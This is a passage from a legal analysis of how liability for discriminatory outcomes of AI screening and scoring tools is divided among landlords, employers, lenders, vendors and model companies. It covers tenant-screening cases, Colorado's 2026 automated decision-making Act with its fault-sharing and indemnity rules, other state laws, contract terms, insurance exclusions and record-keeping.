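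WinnResidential decided which offences counted, how far back to look, which staff could see the full record and whether to reject the applicant. CrimSAFE's default message also included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant. Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have left out old records and charges without a conviction. The court answered that federal law allows companies to report charges less than seven years old, and that liability for not withholding lawful information would extend too far.

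She also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which someone who manipulates a decision-maker can be responsible for the decision. The court rejected this argument too, because CoreLogic had supplied accurate information that WinnResidential had chosen to ask for.

The ruling gives little weight to how the process worked in practice. A landlord can control every software setting without making a considered decision about any applicant. WinnResidential had told a state agency that it didn't know the details of Mikhail's rejection because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Its on-site staff saw only that a record existed, because WinnResidential had set the software to hide the rest.

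The court also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue, since spending money to oppose CoreLogic's practices did not count as an injury. This makes discrimination by software harder to prove in court, because advocacy groups can gather evidence about many refusals more easily than a single tenant can.

### Who designed the score, chose the threshold and had the last word

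Neither court set out a formal test, but they relied on facts that show who designed the score, who chose the threshold, and who made the final decision.

| Arrangement | Design | Threshold | Last word | Supplier's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRent Score, as alleged | SafeRent, in secret | Landlord, without knowing how the score worked | Landlord, which said it couldn't override the result | Claims survived, then a settlement |
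| CrimSAFE | CoreLogic built the filter; the landlord chose what it looked for | Landlord | Landlord | Not liable after trial |
| Landlord tunes a model itself | Landlord's records and the base model | Landlord | Landlord | Model company very unlikely to be liable |
| Vendor tunes a model and sells scores | Vendor's records and the base model | Usually the landlord | Depends on whether staff overrule the score | Uncertain, but closer to SafeRent |

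The design of the score probably matters most because it determines which applicants rank lowest. Moving the threshold changes how many of them the landlord refuses. In the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs said that 45.1% of Black consumers and 18.3% of White consumers had subprime credit scores in October 2021. If a landlord's applicants resembled consumers in general, refusing everyone with a subprime score would mean accepting 54.9% of Black applicants and 81.7% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

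A customer's power to overrule the software should also count for less if the customer rarely uses it. If a landlord accepted only 2 of the 500 applicants the software recommended declining, that power made little difference. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about banks and SCHUFA's credit scores.

A vendor in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, can still make a serious argument that the refusal never comes at the first step, because a landlord always acts after it receives a score, however secret the formula is. The best answer is in the court's reasoning on the cat's paw theory, where it observed that the screening policies hadn't originated with CoreLogic and that WinnResidential wasn't a "mere conduit" for them. A secret score is the vendor's own policy, and a landlord that can't override it looks much more like a conduit. But the cat's paw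 cases concern people who discriminate on purpose, so courts may not extend the theory to a score with an unintended effect.

### Loans and homes in Cases A and B

Suppose the company in Case A is a lender that has tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 20,000 of its own loan decisions. It owes every rejected applicant accurate reasons, and it can't excuse inaccurate ones by saying that only Meta knows what is in the base model. It should run the one-detail-at-a-time test each time it rejects an applicant and keep the result. If its staff chose inaccurate reasons in the past, it shouldn't use those reasons to train the model to write rejection notices.

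A landlord that tunes the model on past rental applications designs the score, chooses the threshold and makes the final decision, so it has no supplier to blame. Meta is only remotely connected to any refusal. If the model disproportionately rejects Black applicants, the landlord must prove that using it is necessary for a legitimate interest, such as getting the rent paid. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve that interest. The experiments by Li and colleagues could help her show this, because cleaning the records before tuning narrowed the gaps between groups. If the landlord used no credit or screening report from another company, it may not owe the applicant any federal notice.

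In Case B, a lender that buys a vendor's tuned model must still give the reasons for a refusal itself. Its contract should require the vendor to supply the main factors behind each refusal and a way to check them, because a general description of the model isn't enough to write an individual notice. Colorado's AI law adds other notice duties.

A tenant refused because of the vendor's score could sue both the landlord and the vendor, but her chances against the vendor depend on where she lives. In Boston she could cite Judge Kelley's reasoning, although other judges don't have to follow it. In New York she would have to show that the vendor directly caused the refusal. The vendor could strengthen its defence by letting landlords see and change the criteria, and the landlord would then take on more of the responsibility for them.

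## Dividing fault by state statute and by contract

American courts have so far mostly had to decide whether an applicant could sue a supplier at all. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further by requiring courts to divide fault for discrimination between the company that supplied an automated tool and the company that used it. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In other states, the division depends largely on contracts. Colorado's law also limits what such contracts can do.

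### What Colorado's law covers

The Act regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and produces scores, rankings, recommendations or other outputs that people use to make decisions about individuals. A tool is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision in one of seven areas, including jobs, lending and the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado. The Act therefore covers private renting outright, whereas the EU AI Act probably covers a landlord's model only if it assesses whether applicants will pay.

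Colorado, like the EU, calls the company that uses the tool the deployer. The deployer must post a notice beforehand and, within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, correct any wrong data about her, and ask for a person to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender's federal adverse action notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it contains everything Colorado requires.

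Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so applicants can't sue over them. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Penalties under the state's Consumer Protection Act can reach $20,000 per violation, so 100 missing notices could in theory cost $2 million.

### When a score materially influences a decision

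An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring the applicant. The legislature left the attorney general to clarify this. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the rule. In the first, a factor was minimal only if its effect was trifling or incidental. In the second, a factor was minimal if it wasn't substantial, for instance because other information played a significantly larger role. In the view of Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, companies would find it easier to escape the law under the second version.

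The attorney general's October draft adopted the second version. The 2024 law that this Act replaces covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision. The legislature dropped that phrase, but the draft rule restores much of that standard.

Both versions presumed that a score had influenced the decision unless the company proved otherwise. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter, quotes the rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. The rules presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores or classifies an applicant and the employer reviews the output before or while deciding. In one example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review, unlike a manager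 who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

The evidence has to show that the reviewer analysed substantial information other than the score, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Enough time will be the hardest of these to show. A recruiter logged as clearing 400 rejections in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each applicant.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the October draft presumed a tool had influenced a decision whenever its output matched the outcome. A trained reviewer who reached the same answer for her own reasons would fall under the law simply because the tool agreed with her. It is fair to object that agreement is weak evidence of influence, but the reviewer can rebut the presumption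 with her notes, and nobody outside the company could otherwise know how she decided. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, wanted the opposite presumption for general-purpose AI tools wherever a human keeps full decision authority. That would have exempted even companies whose staff never use that authority.

The rule also gives employers a difficult choice. An employer that proves its recruiters decided independently avoids the notice duties, but it also proves that any discrimination was the recruiters' doing. If it argues that the score decided the outcome, it can shift more of the blame to the vendor, but it should have been sending notices. It can't easily take one position with the attorney general and the other in court.

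### Who counts as a developer

Under the Act, a company is a "developer" if it makes a covered tool commercially available, makes a component meant for a covered tool, or deliberately modifies a system so that it becomes covered. The third category resembles the EU rule on changing a system's purpose. In Colorado, however, a modification is substantial only if it changes the system's use. An employer that retrained a purchased screening tool would therefore remain only a deployer, even if the retraining affected older applicants enough to make the employer the provider in the EU.

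Three exclusions matter for tuned models:

- **In-house tools.** A company that develops a tool for internal purposes, and doesn't make it available to others for consequential decisions, isn't a developer. It is still a deployer.
- **Earlier developers.** A company that sold a system isn't a developer if an unaffiliated company later modified it in a way that changed its intended, documented, marketed or contracted use.
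- **Unknowing component makers.** A company whose component ends up in a covered tool isn't a developer if it had no actual knowledge of this.

The second exclusion covers most model companies whose customers tune a general model for hiring. It would not cover a company that already advertised its model for ranking candidates, because the tuning would not have changed the model's use.

The third exclusion favors model companies that know less about how customers use their models, because a company that had answered a customer's support questions about rejecting candidates could hardly claim it. But even without the exclusion, the company must still fit one of the three definitions, and a court can hold it liable under the Act's fault rules only if it intended, documented, marketed or contracted for the use.

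| Company | Is it a developer in Colorado? |
|---|---|
| Employer that tunes a model for its own hiring | No, only a deployer |
| Vendor that tunes a model and sells it for screening | Yes |
| Model company whose general model a customer tuned for hiring | Probably not |
| Model company that advertises its model for ranking candidates | Probably |
| Software company that builds a vendor's screening tool into its own product | Yes |

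The attorney general's August draft called the last of these a "midstream developer". The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) describes rules meant to pass documentation, including information about testing, along such chains. Byte Back explains that a midstream developer would have to obtain the earlier developer's documentation and pass it on. A vendor that tunes Llama has no such documentation to collect, because Meta's general model isn't a covered tool. The vendor writes the first documentation, which must describe the categories of training data and the tool's known limitations.

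The statute doesn't address vendors that run the tool themselves, and in August the Department asked how to treat them. Its example was a staffing agency that operates the tool and deals directly with applicants while the employer relies on the results. Either company could reasonably be the deployer, so their contract should at least specify who sends the notices.

### Chatbots and acceptable use policies

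Colorado's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes a general chatbot if no one has contracted, advertised, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits people from using its output in them. Most model companies' current policies are less strict than the one Colorado requires. OpenAI's terms for individuals come closest to meeting the requirement. Anthropic's policy permits hiring decisions under certain conditions, so Claude would not seem to qualify for the exclusion.

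A model company that loses this exemption is liable only if an employer uses the chatbot to make a covered decision and the applicant shows that the company intended or contracted for that use. A policy that permits hiring under conditions is some evidence of this, especially if it is part of the contract. But if the customer ignored the conditions, the model company could answer that it never agreed to that kind of use. Oddly, a conditional permission may therefore leave a model company more exposed to claims over careful customers than over careless ones.

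### How courts would divide the fault

An applicant can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The Act confirms that developers and deployers may both be liable in such a suit, and requires the court to divide fault between them by relative share. The deployer remains responsible for its own acts, while the developer can be liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. Because the Act disclaims any new right to sue, a developer may argue that the applicant still needs a basis in the older law for suing it.

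"Relative fault" is an awkward measure for disparate impact, where a company can be liable without having been careless. The Act doesn't list any factors for dividing fault, so a court would probably look at who chose the training records, who tested the tool, who set the cut-off and who could have noticed the problem. The matched comparison described earlier would help, but it doesn't settle the division. If 3 points of a 12-point gap came from the base model and its maker isn't a developer under the Act, the court can't assign the maker a share under the Act. The vendor that chose the base model would probably be responsible for those points as well.

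Suppose rejected applicants win $1 million in Colorado. The court assigns 70% of the fault to the vendor, which chose the records and never tested them, and 30% to the employer, which set the cut-off and ignored complaints. The amount the applicants receive then depends on whether each company owes only its own share or both are jointly liable for the full $1 million.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Employer pays | Applicants receive |
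|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor insolvent, separate shares | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Vendor insolvent, joint liability | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Employer insolvent, separate shares | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
| Employer insolvent, joint liability | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* concludes that the law rules out joint liability. But the law's text only avoids creating joint liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so existing law still decides the question. In Colorado's ordinary injury cases, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage, but it isn't clear that this rule extends to discrimination awards. If the vendor in the example fails, joint liability would be worth $700,000 to the applicants, and software start-ups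 fail more often than large employers.

These rules apply only to claims under state law, and most applicants would add federal ones. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer that had paid a Title VII award had no right to make a union share the cost, even if the union was partly to blame. An employer that pays a federal award over a vendor's tool therefore needs a contract that lets it recover money from the vendor.

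### The ban on indemnities

Colorado voids any contract term between a developer and a deployer that protects one of them from liability for its own discrimination. If a vendor is 70% at fault and an employer 30%, neither can use the contract to shift its share to the other. Because the Act voids the whole provision, a single sentence covering "all claims by applicants" might fail entirely. Companies should put each party's promise to pay for its own share in a separate clause.

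If the employer had to pay the full $1 million, the vendor's promise to repay $700,000 should be enforceable, because it concerns the vendor's own conduct. It is less clear whether a cap on the vendor's liability would be. If the contract limited that liability to a year's fees of $40,000, the employer would recover $40,000 instead of $700,000, and the cap would work much like an indemnity for the vendor. The Act voids terms that have that effect but preserves other commercial terms between businesses, so both sides would have an argument.

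A developer can still enforce an indemnity against a customer that used the tool in a way the developer hadn't intended or contracted for, provided the developer met its documentation duties. This gives developers a good reason to define permitted uses narrowly.

Federal courts have reached similar results without a statute that divides fault. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit refused to let a building owner pass its whole liability under the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act to its architect, because owners would then have less reason to comply. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit let Los Angeles pursue contractors for disability claims that arose from the contractors' own failures. Both rulings fit Colorado's distinction between a company's own share of fault and someone else's, though neither concerned software.

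### The 2024 law and the legal challenge

Colorado's first AI law, which the legislature passed in 2024 and replaced before it took effect, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their systems. The law would have exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from some of these duties unless they trained the system on their own data, so a small employer that fine-tuned a model on its hiring records would have lost the exemption.

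The 2026 Act drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general, but Goodwin notes that it removes exemptions for banks and credit unions. Goodwin expects the ban on indemnities to push companies into testing their tools anyway, since they can no longer contract away the consequences. That seems likely for a vendor with many customers, but less so for an employer worried that testing would create evidence against it.

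Staney reports that the new law's rules were not yet final on 3 December, less than a month before they were due to apply. The Chamber had asked for at least twelve months to comply, and Crenshaw complains that the attorney general offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, and other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April, and enforcement is on hold (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Staney says the pause will end two weeks after the judge rules. A pause in the attorney general's enforcement probably wouldn't stop applicants from suing under the older discrimination laws, so a court might have to apply the rules on fault and indemnities before anyone enforces the notice duties.

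### California, Illinois and Texas

California's Civil Rights Council has applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools since 1 October 2025. Its definition of an employer's agent includes a company that screens applicants on the employer's behalf, even if software does the screening. This definition is close to the theory in *Mobley*. Employers must keep data from these tools for four years. A court can consider whether a company tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results.

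California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only businesses above certain size thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue, and only tools that make a significant decision without human involvement. A recruiter counts as involved if she understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Case A's recruiters never see the rejected applications, so the rules would cover the employer's model. The employer would have to tell applicants in advance and either let them opt out or offer a human appeal. It could avoid offering the opt-out or appeal if the tool only assessed ability to do the job and worked without unlawful discrimination, which it could hardly show without testing.

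An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, even unintentionally. Employers must also tell applicants and employees about the AI, and can't use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The ZIP code rule is unusually direct about proxies, but it would be hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model that reads whole applications is using addresses this way. These duties fall on the employer, so the amendment does little to divide responsibility between employer and vendor.

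Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, instead prohibits developers and deployers from using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if someone else misused its system, or if it found the violation through its own testing. An employer that accidentally copied its recruiters' bias would break the Illinois rule but not the Texas one.

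### What model companies promise in their contracts

Model companies wrote their indemnities mainly with copyright in mind. OpenAI, for example, promised in its 2023 business terms to defend customers against claims that its services infringed someone's intellectual property, but excluded claims arising from the customer's own training data or from fine-tuning or modification by anyone other than OpenAI. AWS has excluded infringement that wouldn't have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. These indemnities don't cover claims by rejected job applicants.

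Contracts usually place the risk of discrimination claims on the customer instead. Under the same OpenAI terms, the customer had to defend OpenAI against claims related to the customer's own applications, which would include a hiring tool. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires anyone using the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from that use. Meta provides the model "as is", does not promise that it is fit for any purpose, and accepts practically no liability if it isn't.

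In Colorado, Meta's indemnity would probably be enforceable against an employer that tuned Llama for hiring, because Meta isn't a developer or didn't intend the use. OpenAI's indemnity would be less certain if the employer had followed a policy that allows hiring with human review. An applicant could argue that OpenAI had contracted for the use. If that argument succeeded, the indemnity would be void as far as it covered OpenAI's own conduct.

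Warranties are similarly limited. A model company may promise that its service will work as its documentation describes, but for a general model that guarantees little about hiring. Liability caps tied to the customer's fees, like the one in Anthropic's beta terms, can also make a valid claim not worth pursuing, because the fees for tuning a model and running it on a few thousand applications may be very low.

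An employer has more room to negotiate with a hiring software vendor. It could ask the vendor to warrant that it has compared outcomes by age, race and sex, to share the results, and to give notice before changing the base model. It should also set a deadline for the vendor to answer questions about a rejected applicant. Under Colorado's new rules, according to Staney, a deployer has 15 days to answer an applicant's request for more information and 45 days to finish a human review without help from AI. The October draft would also have presumed that an employer knows where its vendor gets personal data. Crenshaw called that infeasible, but an employer can make it feasible by requiring the vendor, in the contract, to disclose its sources.

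### What insurers exclude

Colorado's ban on indemnities doesn't prevent companies from insuring their own share of liability, so insurance may become the main way to pass on the cost. An employer normally relies on employment practices insurance, which covers discrimination claims by staff and applicants. A software vendor has no employment relationship with the people it scores, so it depends on its professional liability insurance, and many of those policies exclude discrimination.

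Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, they have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to commercial general liability policies. These matter little for hiring, because such policies usually exclude employment claims already, but a landlord who relies on one for tenants' claims may want to check for them. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. That wording would leave a vendor whose only product is a tuned model with almost no cover.

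Even without an exclusion, the insurance may not cover a vendor's full share, since these policies often count legal costs towards the limit. If the vendor in the example had a $1 million policy and spent $400,000 on its defence, $600,000 would remain for its $700,000 share. Employers often ask a vendor only for proof that it is insured, but they would learn more from reading the policy's exclusions.

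### Records that prove each company's share

Colorado requires developers to keep records that show compliance, including version identifiers and changelogs, for at least three years. Deployers must keep theirs for at least three years after each decision. A version number shows which model rejected an applicant but not why, and it does not help with testing if that version can no longer be run, as may soon be the case with tuned copies of GPT-4.1.

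| Company | Records worth keeping | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The exact text sent to the model, its output, the version and the settings | What the tool actually did |
| Employer | Which files recruiters opened, for how long, and when they disagreed with the tool | Whether the review was real |
| Vendor | The training file, its sources, the base model's name and version, and test results | How much of the gap came with tuning |
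| Vendor | Instructions, warnings and update notices, with dates | Whether the employer used the tool as intended |
| Model company | The policy the customer accepted, old marketing pages and support messages | Whether it contracted for or knew about the use |

Each company has a reason to keep the records that help it and discard the rest. An employer that kept only the tool's scores could not rebut a vendor's claim that recruiters had overruled good recommendations. A vendor that deleted its training file could not show that an employer's settings caused the gap. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence when it should expect a lawsuit, but not for failing to create that evidence in the first place.

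Ten thousand applications of 1,000 tokens each come to about 35 megabytes of text, so storage costs are a poor excuse for not keeping them. With open weights, the vendor can keep one copy of the base model and the small LoRA add-on for every version, and rerun any decision years later. With a closed model, the customer has to rely on test results saved while the model was still available. Data protection law doesn't let a company keep applications from people in the EU indefinitely on the chance that someone sues.

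The companies should also agree on how to prove that a record is genuine. One simple method is to give both sides a cryptographic hash of the training file when tuning starts. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so the vendor can keep its clients' records confidential and still prove later which file it used.

### Colorado's rules in Cases A and B

In Case A, the employer probably bears the liability alone, because it has no vendor to share it with. It is a deployer but not a developer, because it built the tool for its own hiring. Its model rejects people without anyone reading their applications, so the employer couldn't deny that the output materially influenced the decision. From January, it would have to give each rejected applicant in Colorado an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. Meta didn't market, document or contract for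 this use, and its licence may require the employer to pay if an applicant sues Meta. The employer could insure its liability.

In Case B, the vendor is a developer because it sells the tool for screening, and the employer is the deployer. If the employer followed the vendor's instructions, a court could divide the fault between them. If the employer used the tool to choose staff for promotion, against those instructions, the vendor could avoid liability under the Act. The model company could share the fault only if it had marketed or documented its model for hiring, or contracted for that use, for example by publishing a case study about the vendor's product or helping to design it.

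The employer in Case B should obtain the vendor's test results, version history and proof of insurance when it signs the contract. If the vendor later becomes insolvent, the employer may have to defend the tool in court without anyone who knows how it was trained.
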